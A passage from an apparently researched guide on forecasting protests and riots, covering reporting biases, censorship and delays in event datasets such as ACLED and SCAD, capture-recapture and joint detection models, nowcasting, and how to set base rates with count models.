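The dispute is about armed violence, but the same problem affects forecasts of unrest. Mobile phone penetration was among the most robust predictors in Hlatshwayo and Redl's model. It may predict news of protests rather than protests themselves. If so, the model will give low probabilities to places with few phones, and those forecasts will appear accurate when checked against a dataset that misses the same protests.

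Weidmann had also used the two Afghan records in 2015 to check the details of events found in both. UCDP's casualty ranges mostly agreed with the military's figures, but its locations were less reliable, and he advised against using such data for analyses at scales finer than 50 kilometres. Errors of that size are too large for forecasts of small districts, though not for forecasts of whole countries.

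### Language and the international press

A local newspaper may report a protest that international newspapers don't. Herkenrath and Knoll (2011), in *Protest events in international press coverage*, collected about 1,800 protests from 2006 in Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay. Only 5.3 percent of those in the national press also appeared in English-language international newspapers. The percentage differed between the three countries even after the researchers controlled for crowd size, the presence of well-known people and whether the protest became a riot. An analyst therefore can't correct an English-language dataset by multiplying every country's count by the same number.

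Even among foreign outlets, coverage of protests in China differed by language. Chinese-language media outside the mainland, including those in Hong Kong and Taiwan, covered 84 of the protests Göbel and Steinhardt studied, while English-language media covered 25. These findings are most relevant to datasets that rely on English-language news, such as SCAD and the Mass Mobilization project.

Demarest and Langer used Nigerian sources to build a dataset of events in Nigeria from April 2014 to March 2015, and compared it with SCAD and ACLED. The datasets differed in both the total number of events and their distribution within the country. In a later review, Demarest and Langer add that the international sources under-recorded protests in particular. Using even more local sources can help further. In a study they cite of violence in Indonesia, district news sources recorded more incidents than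 provincial newspapers.

Local sources have their own biases. Clarke compared the locally sourced Egyptian dataset with records kept by two activist groups and found that it undercounted small labour protests outside the capital. Shaver and colleagues cite research by Davenport and Ball on Guatemala, where records of violence from newspapers, human rights organisations and interviews each had different biases.

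### Censorship

Göbel and Steinhardt found that censorship in China removes most of the advantage domestic news has in countries with a free press, where it is usually a much better source than foreign news. Domestic news covered only 39 of the 3,107 protests in their data, or 1.3 percent, although local journalists greatly outnumber foreign correspondents. Social media covered 93 percent.

The 93 percent figure should be treated with some caution, because the researchers had no independent list of all protests. They pooled the protests found in their four types of source, and most of the pool came from social media. They therefore added a check that did not depend on the pool. They expected people to protest less on public holidays, when offices are closed, and in heavy rain, so a good dataset should show fewer protests on those days. Social media data fitted this expectation better than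 data from dissident websites or traditional news.

Censors seem to have concentrated on a narrow class of protests. Social media contained 82 percent of the protests about disputes with officials or the police, but only 16 of the 59 that challenged the political regime, and domestic news contained none of the 59. Dissident websites had the opposite bias. Challenges to the regime made up 16 percent of the protests they covered, compared with 0.6 percent on social media. A forecaster who used only Chinese social media would therefore have had a poor record of the protests that most worried the government, despite having a good record of wage disputes.

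The social media data came from two activists, Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, who searched Weibo for protests and checked and published what they found. Their collection stops in June 2016, when they were arrested.

In the three Chinese cities, domestic and international news together missed more than 95 percent of ordinary protests, so foreign reporting did not make up for censorship at home. GDELT Project's *Cairo Review Article on Egyptian Protests* quotes an argument that it does in Egypt, because GDELT monitors media all over the world and a crackdown attracts their attention. That may be true of a famous confrontation in Cairo.

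### When attention moves

Identical marches may get into the news in one month and not in another. Hellmeier, Weidmann and Rød (2018), in *In the Spotlight*, studied 11,710 protests against governments in 67 autocracies from 2003 to 2012 and counted the news agency reports on each one, which averaged 1.9. They classed 510 protests with more than five reports as prominent, then examined coverage over the following three weeks.

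Protests held soon after a prominent one received 34 percent more reports than otherwise similar protests, whether the prominent protest had been in the same city or elsewhere in the country. When the researchers also controlled for conditions specific to each country in each year, both increases fell to about 20 percent. The effect had disappeared by the fourth to sixth week, and it did not extend to neighbouring countries.

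Hellmeier and colleagues could study only protests that had at least one report. If extra attention after a big protest also leads reporters to cover small ones they would otherwise have ignored, a dataset will show more small protests even if the number that took place hasn't changed. A model trained on it could overestimate how strongly one protest sets off others.

There is less evidence that bigger news elsewhere crowds out coverage of protests. In one of the study's models, more unrest in other parts of the world went with slightly fewer reports per protest, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for prominent protests.

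Journalists also lose interest in a story. One journalist told Shaver and colleagues that even major protests lose coverage as they drag on, and another said that a protest in a place that always has them may not be worth writing about. Recorded unrest could therefore fall while people are still marching. Shaver and colleagues also cite work by von Borzyskowski and Wahman showing that the media report political violence less fully before elections than afterwards, so a recorded rise after polling day may partly reflect better reporting.

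### Are poorer countries always under-recorded?

Shaver and colleagues cite studies that found fuller coverage of events in Western countries than in Africa, which gives some support to the idea that poorer countries have thinner records. But individual countries often don't fit that pattern. ACLED had 85 percent of the events that Shaver and colleagues found in their own photo and video search for Myanmar, but only 37 percent of those they found for South Africa, which is much richer. It was also missing 22 to 50 percent of the 18 incidents that the freelance journalists reported in Mozambique and 56 to 62 percent of the 34 they reported in Peru. With so few incidents, the ranking of those two countries could easily change with more data.

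Göbel and Steinhardt also list several older estimates of the share of a city's protests that the domestic media covered. The table below combines these estimates with the results above.

| Place and period | Record tested | Share of known protests it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cities, 1960s to 1990s | Four domestic newspapers | 80% |
| A US state capital, 1990s | Two domestic newspapers | 46% |
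| Minsk, during the transition from communism | Domestic news | 38% |
| South Africa, 2012 to 2013 | ACLED | Less than 15% (from total counts) |
| Washington, 1982 and 1991 | Two newspapers and three television channels | 13% and 7% |
| Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay, 2006 | English-language international newspapers | 5.3% |
| Three Chinese cities, 2014 to 2016 | Domestic news | 1.3% |
| Three Chinese cities, 2014 to 2016 | English-language international news | 0.8% |

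The studies used different sources and different lists of known protests, so the table can't be used to rank countries, but it does show that coverage can be low in a rich country. Washington had a lower rate than Minsk, perhaps because it has so many demonstrations that editors see little reason to report an ordinary one. The Chinese cities are among China's main commercial centres, and Göbel and Steinhardt chose them partly because they expected coverage to be better there than in the rest of the country.

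Coverage can vary just as much within a country. Dollbaum compared one of the Russian activist datasets with fuller local records in two regions. In Perm, the activist dataset had 45 protests and the local record had 167, or about one for every four. In Tyumen, the counts were 20 and 295, or about one for every fifteen. The Tyumen record also included official data on applications to hold protests, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, a single coverage rate for Russia would have been badly wrong for at least one of the two regions.

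A forecaster therefore learns more about a place's sources by asking who reports from there, in which language and at what risk, than by looking at its income.

### Duplicates and false events

Datasets can also overcount events in heavily covered places. Besides misplacing events, as GDELT did with kidnappings in Nigeria, software can enter an event several times or record one that never happened. *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (Miller, Kishi and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. A program may take a verbal "attack" for a physical one, or treat a film that "bombed" at the box office as an explosion. An article marking the anniversary of an attack can produce a new event with the wrong date. Translated and reprinted stories add more duplicates. Miller and colleagues work on competing human-coded datasets, but the errors they describe are familiar ones.

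The resulting counts can be very high. According to The Cairo Review's *Egypt’s Protests by the Numbers*, GDELT recorded 54,677 protests in Egypt between 30 June 2013 and the end of 2015, or about 60 a day. The article warns that GDELT tends to overstate heavily reported events. *Supplementary Materials for "Online Social Networks and Offline Protest"* gives a GDELT total of over 120,000 "unique" protests in 16 Arab countries, including Qatar and Oman, from November 2010 to December 2011, an average of about 18 per country per day.

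A large total doesn't prove that the data are inflated. The Arab Spring began during those months, and the South African police log shows that a country can have eleven protests a day without a revolution. But nobody can tell from the total alone how many of the rows are duplicates.

Missed protests and duplicate reports can also combine to exaggerate differences between countries. For example, two countries might have 20 protests each. In the first, the press reports half of them, once each, so the dataset has 10 rows for that country. In the second, the press reports every protest four times, which produces 60 duplicates. If the software misses a quarter of these duplicates, the dataset has 35 rows for the second country, which then appears to have three and a half times as many protests as the first.

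## Estimating and correcting for missing and late reports

Whether a forecaster should correct for missing events depends on whether the forecast is about recorded events or all events. If it will be settled by whether ACLED lists a riot in country X, adding an estimate of the riots ACLED never records would make the forecast too high. Late reports still matter, because the latest weeks look calmer than they were until those reports are added. A relief agency cares about all riots, so it also needs an estimate of the ones ACLED never records.

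### Capture–recapture

Researchers can estimate the total number of protests from two overlapping lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond. Biologists net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish. Similarly, suppose newspaper A lists 60 protests, newspaper B lists 40, and 20 are on both lists. A lists half of B's protests. If A also lists half of all protests, there were 120.

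The estimated total is the product of the two newspapers' counts divided by the number of protests both reported, here 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120. National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* gives this formula as the Petersen estimator. Merging the lists would give 80 protests, so the method adds an estimated 40 that neither newspaper reported. Because the lists share so few protests, the estimate has a 95 percent range of roughly 90 to 150 from chance alone.

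The method assumes that A is equally likely to find a protest whether or not B found it. Copying breaks this assumption and makes the estimate too low. Suppose B reprints A's stories about 10 protests it would otherwise have missed. B now has 50 protests and shares 30 with A, so the estimate falls to 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. If B reprints everything in A, the estimate falls to 80 and omits the 40 protests that neither source reported.

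Even without copying, the estimate will be too low if both papers are more likely to report the same kind of event. For example, suppose there are 50 large protests and 200 small ones, and each paper independently reports 80 percent of the large ones and 10 percent of the small ones. Each then lists 60 protests, of which they share 34, and the estimate is 106 when the true total is 250. Estimating large and small protests separately gives the correct totals of 50 and 200. But the estimate of 200 depends on only two shared small protests, and a third would have cut it to 133.

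Other problems make the estimate too high. If the two papers give different dates for 5 of the 20 shared protests and the analyst fails to match them, the estimate rises from 120 to 160. False events also raise it, since they usually appear on only one list. The estimate is also too high if one paper covers the north and the other covers the south.

Two lists aren't enough to test whether the papers report protests independently, because there are three counts (A only, B only and both) and three unknowns (the total and each paper's detection probability). A third list makes a check possible. If the three possible pairs give very different totals, at least one pair is not independent. Agreement between the pairs is less informative, because all three papers may be ignoring the same small protests. The National Academies also describe log-linear models, which can allow for links between lists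 and for events that are easier to find than others.

Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan, who helped create SCAD, proposed this method for event data in an article that the Strauss Center summarises in *No News Is Good News*. SCAD draws on two news agencies, the Associated Press (AP) and Agence France-Presse (AFP). Hendrix and Salehyan estimated that 24 percent of social conflict events in Africa go unreported, according to *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas and colleagues, 2016).

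The 24 percent figure is probably too low. Both agencies write for an international audience, and Miller and colleagues point out that adding international media mostly brings in more reports of the same major events. The South African police log has seven protests for every one in ACLED, which suggests a much larger gap. The 24 percent is better read as the share missing among events that an international agency could plausibly have covered.

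The estimate also depends on how the news is coded. Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues, in *Supplemental Appendix for The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias*, counted the African country-months in 2012 and 2013 in which each agency reported state repression, such as arrests, tear gas or killings. They counted the same 1,092 country-months twice, once with SCAD's human coding and once with ICEWS's machine coding. The last column below applies the formula to their counts.

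| Dataset | AP only | AFP only | Both | Total seen | Capture–recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAD | 23 | 55 | 21 | 99 | 159 |
| ICEWS | 43 | 219 | 106 | 368 | 457 |

One estimate is nearly three times the other, even though both use the same agencies, countries and months. ICEWS has broader categories of repression, and its software probably also picked up some events that weren't repression. Capture–recapture can't show which dataset is right, because it only estimates how many country-months would qualify under each dataset's own coding.

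Estimates that agree can also mislead, as a study of Colombia shows. Bagozzi and colleagues counted the combinations of municipality and year between 2000 and 2009 for which Reuters or the Spanish agency EFE reported rebel or paramilitary violence against civilians. The formula gives 725 with UCDP's Georeferenced Event Dataset and 721 with ICEWS. But in three of the four lists (one for each agency in each dataset), more than half of the entries did not match a much fuller local record from CINEP, a Colombian research centre. With that many mismatches, the close agreement between the two estimates may well be a coincidence.

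### Modelling occurrence and detection together

Capture–recapture estimates one total for a whole period, but forecasters usually want a probability for each country-month. Detection also varies between country-months. Cook and colleagues therefore built a model that estimates occurrence and detection together. Let F be the probability that at least one event occurs in a country-month, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second source miss it. Each country-month has four possible results.

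| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both sources report an event | (1 − a)(1 − b)F |
| Only the first does | (1 − a)bF |
| Only the second does | a(1 − b)F |
| Neither does | (1 − F) + abF |

The last row has two parts because a month with no reports may have had no event, or may have had one that both sources missed. F can vary with predictors of unrest, such as population, and a and b can vary with predictors of reporting, such as how much an agency writes about the country. A computer then finds the weights on these predictors that make the observed pattern of reports most probable.

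With one source, we can observe only the share of months with a report, which is (1 − a)F. A share of 10 percent could mean that events occurred in 10 percent of months and none were missed, or that they occurred in 50 percent of months and four out of five were missed. One-source versions of the model separate a from F by assuming an exact mathematical form for F, but Cook and colleagues cite a textbook's warning that these work "theoretically but not in any practical sense". Their own results from African data support this warning. When they merged AP and AFP into one source and assumed constant detection, the model estimated the share of missed country-months at about 0.1 percent.

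The same data gave a very different answer when the agencies were kept separate. AP missed an estimated 71 percent of repressive country-months and AFP missed 50 percent, so about 36 percent were missed by both. Cook and colleagues also used capture–recapture to estimate that 14 percent of repression events go unreported. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a month can contain several events and should be harder to miss than a single event. Forecasters should treat both figures as rough guides.

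These numbers can be used to estimate how often a country-month with no reported repression actually had some. Neither agency reported repression in 993 of the 1,092 country-months. If the true number of repressive country-months was 159, as the formula gives for SCAD, then 60 of those 993, or about 6 percent, had unreported repression. The share would be higher in countries the agencies rarely cover.

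Cook and colleagues then let detection vary between countries according to how many stories on other subjects each agency ran about each country. Where an agency ran more such stories, it missed less repression. The estimated effect of national income was close to zero in an ordinary model, but in the joint model richer countries had less repression. Cook and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model missed this difference because the agencies were more likely to report repression in richer countries.

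They also tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets in which the two sources missed about 35 and 20 percent of events, and missed more where the predictor of unrest was high. The ordinary model underestimated the predictor's effect by about 40 percent. Its 95 percent interval never contained the true value, while the joint model's did 96 percent of the time. The joint model still worked well when the sources were moderately correlated, but the one-source version did better when the correlation was strongly positive.

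Those sources were good by the standards of protest news. Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues (2018), in *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data*, reran the simulations with sources that missed 85 and 90 percent of events. The joint model still had less bias than the alternatives, but its estimates of an effect whose true size was 1 had a standard deviation of 1.2, compared with 0.08 before. The estimates were this imprecise because the two sources shared only 1.5 percent of events, or about four in each simulated dataset. A simpler version with constant detection did better but was still imprecise. Pairing a source that missed 10 percent of events with one that missed 90 percent worked much better than using two poor sources. The method would be hopeless with domestic news and English-language foreign news in the three Chinese cities, where each contained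 about 1 percent of known protests.

Bagozzi and colleagues also compared the model's predictions for Africa with an independent index of human rights protection. The correlation was −0.59 with either SCAD or ICEWS data, so countries with better protection tended to have lower predicted repression. When the model assumed constant detection, the correlation was −0.54 for SCAD and −0.52 for ICEWS. Modelling the reporting therefore seems to have helped a little, although the index is annual and so is a weak test of whether the model picked the right months.

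Applying this method to protests requires three assumptions. The two sources must be independent once the model accounts for the predictors, neither may report events that didn't happen, and the model must include a variable that affects reporting but not unrest. The number of other news stories is a reasonable choice for that variable, but it may be related to unrest if an agency posts more staff to a country where it expects trouble. Warning signs include very wide error ranges and a detection probability close to 100 percent for a country with a censored press.

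ACLED has far too many sources to model one by one, so Cook and colleagues suggest sorting them into international, national and regional groups and treating each group as one source. This works only if coders record every source that reported an event. If they stop at the first source, the groups will appear to overlap less than they do, and the estimate of missing events will be too high. The model also covers only whether any event occurred. To estimate the number of protests, Cook and colleagues say, the analyst would need a sample with known true counts.

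### Late reports

Late reports are easier to correct for than missing ones, because they eventually appear in the data. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each event first appeared. They needed repeated downloads because ACLED changes an event's time stamp whenever it edits the record.

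More than half of the events appeared within two weeks and about 84 percent within 20 weeks. For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the 30 June file had 445 events, and by December the count had risen to 870. Anyone comparing that week with an older one in the June file could have mistaken the reporting delay for a sudden drop in events.

Protests were among the fastest events to appear, so the correction for them should be smaller than these figures imply. In the raw data, explosions and other remote violence were slow to appear, while battles seemed to appear quickly. After adjustment for differences between countries, however, battles and violence against civilians were the slowest. Events with more deaths appeared sooner.

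Delays were longer in parts of Central and West Africa than in southern Africa. Events appeared fastest in democracies, more slowly in closed autocracies, and slowest in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair. Government censorship was associated with longer delays, but media self-censorship was associated with shorter ones. Razakason and colleagues suggest that heavily self-censored media may suppress some stories entirely, leaving only the events that came out quickly to be measured. National income made little difference once the model included these conditions.

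Reporting delays can differ greatly between countries, as Sudan and Cameroon show. In Sudan, most of the events that eventually appeared in the dataset did so in the first five weeks, even though the country was at war. In Cameroon, an event still missing from the dataset was most likely to appear around week 13. Riots became more likely to appear as the weeks passed in Cameroon, but less likely in Sudan. Within Cameroon, events about 250 kilometres from the capital took longer to appear than those near the capital or in remote areas.

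Razakason and colleagues describe the delays but do not correct for them. Epidemiologists have long made such corrections, called nowcasting, and used them widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. The simplest version divides the count for each recent period by the share of events that are normally in the dataset that long afterwards. In the invented example below, the forecaster has worked out those shares from past protests in the same country.

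| Age of the week's data | Protests recorded so far | Usual share entered by this age | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| 3 weeks | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| 2 weeks | 36 | 72% | 50 |
| 1 week | 25 | 50% | 50 |

The recorded counts fall by almost half, but the corrected counts are flat. A persistence forecast based on the latest week's recorded count would have predicted 25 protests instead of 50.

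To get the shares, the forecaster needs old downloads. For each week that is now at least 20 weeks old, the forecaster compares the number of protests in the file downloaded one week later with the number in today's file, then does the same for the files from two weeks later, three weeks later and so on. Weekly totals are enough. A country with few protests may need figures from similar countries, though the contrast between Sudan and Cameroon shows how risky this can be.

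Dividing a count by the share of events usually reported by that point leaves a count of zero unchanged. For rare events, adding the number of reports still expected works better. If a country averages one riot every two weeks and 60 percent of riots appear in ACLED within a week, the expected number still missing from the latest week is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If riots occur independently, there is about an 18 percent chance that the latest week had at least one riot that ACLED has not yet entered.

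Delay can also affect how a question resolves. For example, a question might resolve yes if ACLED, as downloaded on 28 February 2027, lists a riot in country X in January. A riot on 31 January would count only if ACLED added it within four weeks. If country X has delays like Cameroon's, ACLED could easily add it too late, so the forecast probability should be lower than the probability that a riot occurs.

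All of this assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, which they may not if ACLED gains or loses a source. Large batches of old events can also distort the correction. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old, all from one source. Razakason and colleagues counted fewer than half as many there in all of 2023. If the forecaster includes such a batch when calculating the usual shares, recent weeks will look far less complete than they are and the correction will be too large, so the researchers removed the largest batches. A forecaster can check the method by comparing old corrected counts with the numbers that ACLED eventually published. If the corrected counts are repeatedly too high or too low, the delays have changed.

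### Ranges for when there is only one source

Often the forecaster has only one usable source and no fuller record to compare it with, but can still recompute the forecast under several assumed detection probabilities to see how much it changes. Suppose a dataset records six riots in a country over the past 60 months, or 0.1 a month. Dividing 0.1 by the detection probability gives an estimate of the true monthly rate, r. If riots occur independently at this rate and it stays steady, the chance of at least one next month is 1 − e^(−r).

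| Assumed detection probability | Estimated riots per month | Chance of at least one next month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 80% | 0.13 | 12% |
| 43% | 0.23 | 21% |
| 15% | 0.67 | 49% |

The lower two probabilities are Shaver and colleagues' estimate for violent events in ACLED and the upper limit that the South African police log implies for protests. Even a range as wide as 10 to 49 percent can inform a decision. If an aid agency would move its staff when the chance of a riot exceeds 25 percent, the break-even detection probability is about 35 percent. The agency then only has to judge whether the dataset records more or less than that share of riots in that country.

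Comparisons between countries also depend on how much their detection probabilities differ. If one country has 30 recorded protests and another has 10, the first had more protests unless its detection probability was at least three times as high. That is easily possible if the first has a free press and the second does not.

Asking the people who code the data is another way to get a range. To do this for deaths in war, Vesco and colleagues held a workshop with 15 UCDP coders and then surveyed 13 of them in May and June 2023, as described in their 2024 preprint. For a given number of reported deaths, each coder rated how likely the true number was to fall into each of several ranges. For an event with 13 reported deaths, one coder's answers gave a 64 percent probability that the true number was exactly 13, about 21 percent that it was higher and 15 percent that it was lower.

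Users of UCDP's data might not know that UCDP instructs its coders to enter three deaths when a news report says only that "many" people died, and 24 when it says "dozens". The coders considered "dozens" more likely than most figures to be an exaggeration.

The researchers fitted a probability distribution to the coders' answers so they could apply it to any reported number. On average, the coders expected about two deaths when one was reported and about 130 when 100 were reported. They expected the reported number to be slightly too high only when it was above roughly 23,000. To get a range for a whole country, the researchers drew a plausible number of deaths for each event, added them up and repeated this 1,000 times. For Syria in 2020 to 2022, their central estimate was almost 60 percent above UCDP's total. For Ethiopia, it was close to UCDP's total, but they estimated about a 10 percent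 chance that this total was at least 10,000 too low and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

Oddly, Syria got a larger relative correction than Ethiopia, although the researchers had chosen Syria as an example of a country with good information and Ethiopia as one with bad information. The final model doesn't account for the quality of a country's information. Its estimates of underreporting are higher for small events, and Syria had many of these, while a single entry of 75,340 deaths made up much of Ethiopia's total.

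The survey also covered only deaths in events that UCDP had recorded. The coders could not know how many events they never heard about, which is what a protest forecaster needs to know. Vesco and colleagues also warn against applying the results to other datasets. A similar survey about protests would have to ask people who hear about events that don't make the news, such as local journalists and activists. They could list the last ten marches they know of, and the forecaster could check how many are in the dataset.

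## Working out a base rate

A base rate is how often a defined kind of event occurs in a defined place over a defined length of time. It gives a forecaster a starting probability before they read any news. Working one out takes five steps.

1. Fix the event, the threshold and the source that will settle the question.
2. Choose a period in which the dataset's coverage of the place was stable.
3. Count the events in that period.
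4. Convert the count to the length of the forecast window.
5. Adjust for recent activity and for known dates, such as elections.

### The threshold and the period

Some of ForecastBench's ACLED questions, like the one about Sri Lankan protests, ask whether a country will exceed its recent average. Others, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also lists, ask whether it will exceed ten times the sum of that average and one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used 20 of each, covering 30 countries. Five of the 40 questions (12.5 percent) resolved yes. Answering 0 percent every time would have given a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent.

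Tenfold increases in protests are rare, but 50 percent is usually too high a starting estimate even for the chance that a month will exceed the average, because a few busy months pull the average up. If a country has 10 protests in each of eleven months and 130 in the twelfth, its average is 20 a month, and only one month in twelve exceeds it.

The period used to calculate a base rate should be as long as stable coverage allows. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (Browning, Patten and colleagues, 2024) studied South Asia from 2010 to 2014, partly to avoid 2016, when ACLED expanded its capacity there and changed its reporting methods. Five years is short for rare events. Ten riots in five years gives a rate of two a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 1 to 3.7 a year. The probability of a riot next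 month could therefore be from 8 to 26 percent.

### Converting to the forecast window

For a window of any length, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one event becomes 1 − e^(−m), where m is the number of events expected in that window. It still assumes independent events at a constant rate. At two events a year, m is 2 for a year and 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.17 for a month.

| Window | Expected events | At least one | At least two |
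|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.04 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 month | 0.17 | 15% | 1% |
| 3 months | 0.50 | 39% | 9% |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 86% | 59% |

The same record therefore supports a forecast of 4 percent or 86 percent, depending on the window. Unlike a rate, a probability does not scale in proportion to time. Dividing the yearly 86 percent by 12 gives about 7 percent a month, roughly half the correct 15 percent, and multiplying the monthly 15 percent by 12 gives about 180 percent. If the probability for one window is p, the expected count is −ln(1 − p). Scaling that count to the length of another window and applying 1 − e^(−count) gives the probability for that window.

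### Why clustered protests break the formula

Protests set off other protests, and a grievance that brings people out in one town often brings them out in the next. The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent, so it can mislead when they cluster. Suppose a country had 20 riots in ten years, with ten in each of two years and none in the other eight. The average is two a year, which the formula converts to an 86 percent chance of at least one riot in a given year, but only 20 percent of the years had any.

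Colombia shows how large bursts of protest can be. According to ACLED's *10 Conflicts to Worry About in 2022* (2022), the country had more than 900 demonstration events in May 2021, at the peak of protests that began over a tax reform. In the twelve months from June 2023, ACLED recorded between 2,250 and 2,999 protests and riots there, or roughly 190 to 250 a month. Even at a constant rate of 250 a month, the top of that range, a month with 900 events would practically never occur, and about two thirds of months would have between 234 and 266.

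The constant-rate formula comes from the Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the counts equals their mean. The negative binomial distribution keeps the same mean but lets the rate vary, so the counts spread out more. *Understanding Complex Patterns in Social, Geographic, and Economic Inequities in COVID-19 Mortality* (2022), a study of American death counts, gives the negative binomial variance as μ + μ²/φ, where μ is the mean and a smaller φ means more clustering. Some works define φ as the reciprocal of this. In *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026), for example, a φ near zero means no clustering, so it helps to check which definition a software package uses.

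In the ten-year example, the mean μ is 2 and the variance is 16, so φ = 2² ÷ (16 − 2) = 0.29. The chance of a year with no events is (φ ÷ (φ + μ))^φ, or 55 percent.

| Riots in a year | Constant rate | Negative binomial | The ten-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 55% | 80% |
| Ten or more | 0.005% | 5% | 20% |

The negative binomial allows for more quiet years and more very bad ones than the constant rate does. It doesn't match such an extreme record, but it comes much closer. Researchers often use it for protest counts. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) rejected the Poisson model because the variance of the protest counts was much larger than their mean.

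A value of φ estimated from yearly counts may not suit monthly counts, because bursts of unrest can last less than a year. A simpler check is to divide the record into windows as long as the period in the question and calculate the share that contain an event. With 60 months of data, this works well for a monthly question but badly for a yearly one, because there are only five yearly windows.

### Recent activity

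The negative binomial describes how months differ from one another, but it gives the same forecast during an uprising as during a long calm. A forecaster usually knows whether the current year is quiet or bad, and can use that. In the ten-year example, the chance of a riot in a given month was zero in the quiet years and about 57 percent in the two bad ones, if the riots were spread at random through the year.

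The simplest way to adjust for persistence is to calculate one rate for months that followed unrest and another for months that followed quiet. Here is an invented record of 120 months.

| Previous month | Months | With a riot | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| No riot | 102 | 9 | 9% |
| All | 120 | 18 | 15% |

The forecast should be 50 percent if there was a riot last month and 9 percent if there wasn't, rather than the overall rate of 15 percent in both cases.

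Browning and colleagues used a more elaborate version, the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The expected number of events in week t is

λ(t) = μ + α × Σ y(s) g(t − s),

where μ is now a baseline rate, y(s) is the number of events in an earlier week s, and g sets how the influence of an event fades with time. In this basic form, α is the average number of further events that one event sets off directly. If α is 0.5, each spontaneous protest leads to half a protest, which leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. A baseline of one protest a month then produces an average of two a month.

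Browning and colleagues fitted extended versions of this model to weekly counts from Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The self-exciting models fitted better overall than a model with only a baseline rate for each district, but in several cases, particularly in Sri Lanka, the estimated α was close to zero and the baseline seemed to be enough. Of the memory lengths they tried (12, 26 and 52 weeks), 52 weeks fitted best for every country and event type. Protests and riots had higher baselines than other types of event, which suggests that more of them start independently of earlier events.

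The model had the same weakness as a persistence forecast. When the researchers used it to predict the first three months of 2015, its 95 percent ranges contained most of the observed totals but missed the surge of protests and riots during Bangladesh's political crisis. The preceding year had been quiet, so the model had little recent activity to build on.

*Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time* (Braha, 2023) describes unrest as switching between phases. Braha used yearly newspaper-based data on 170 countries from 1946 to 2017 and found two phases, calm and intense, in 81 of those countries. His measure includes guerrilla warfare and assassinations as well as protests and riots. He compares a phase to a climate and a burst of unrest to weather. A calm phase can still contain a burst, so one riot last month is weaker evidence of a lasting change than six months of riots.

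A forecaster can combine several methods. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, made statistical forecasts for ACLED and other questions by averaging the probabilities from a persistence forecast, three standard time-series models and a Poisson or negative binomial count model. When fewer than two of these worked, they used the past frequency with Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half an event and half a non-event to the record. No riots in 24 months then gives 0.5 ÷ 25, or 2 percent, instead of an overconfident zero.

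### Elections and other known dates

Some protests happen on the same date every year. The Argentine entries in the Carnegie Endowment's tracker include a march on International Women's Day, another on the anniversary of the 1976 coup, and the eleventh annual "Ni Una Menos" march against femicide. The record for 8 March in previous years is a much better guide than the average day to whether there will be a protest in Buenos Aires on that date.

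Election unrest is less predictable because it often comes after the vote. The tracker lists protests in Afghanistan in November 2019 over delays in the final count of an election held in September. In Angola in 2022, the trigger was the Constitutional Court's dismissal of the runner-up's complaint. A forecaster should therefore mark the dates for results and court rulings as well as polling day. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) found that past electoral activity helped to predict the onset of crises, though the paper forecasts armed conflict and American travel warnings, not protests.

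An adjustment for circumstances such as an election should multiply the expected number of events, not the probability of at least one. Suppose an ordinary month has 0.5 expected riots, which gives a 39 percent chance of at least one, and riots are three times as frequent around elections. A month around an election then has 1.5 expected riots and a 78 percent chance of at least one. Tripling the probability instead would give an impossible 118 percent.

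A forecaster can easily count an election twice when adjusting a base rate. Say a country had 12 riots in 60 months, with three of them in the three election months and nine in the other 57. The rate is 1.0 riots a month in election months and 0.16 in ordinary ones, a ratio of about 6.3. Multiplying the overall average of 0.2 by that ratio gives nearly 1.3 riots for an election month, which is too high because the average already includes the elections. The same problem arises if a forecaster raises the rate for a tense campaign and then again for the protests that the campaign has already caused.

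A country that ACLED has covered only since 2018 or later may have had just two or three national elections in that time. Forecasters then have to estimate the size of the election adjustment largely from other countries' data. Some of the recorded rise after an election may also come from fuller reporting.

### Countries with thin records

When a country has little data, partial pooling can estimate its base rate by combining its own record with the average of similar countries. The estimate depends more on the country's own record as that record grows. Suppose a country has only three months of data and no events, while similar countries average four events a month. Three months is too little data to support a rate of zero, but using the average would ignore the three quiet months. Partial pooling gives a rate between zero and four.

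One way to do this is to describe the rates in similar countries with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β (this α has nothing to do with the one in the Hawkes process). The mean is α ÷ β. After n months with k events, the estimate becomes

(α + k) ÷ (β + n).

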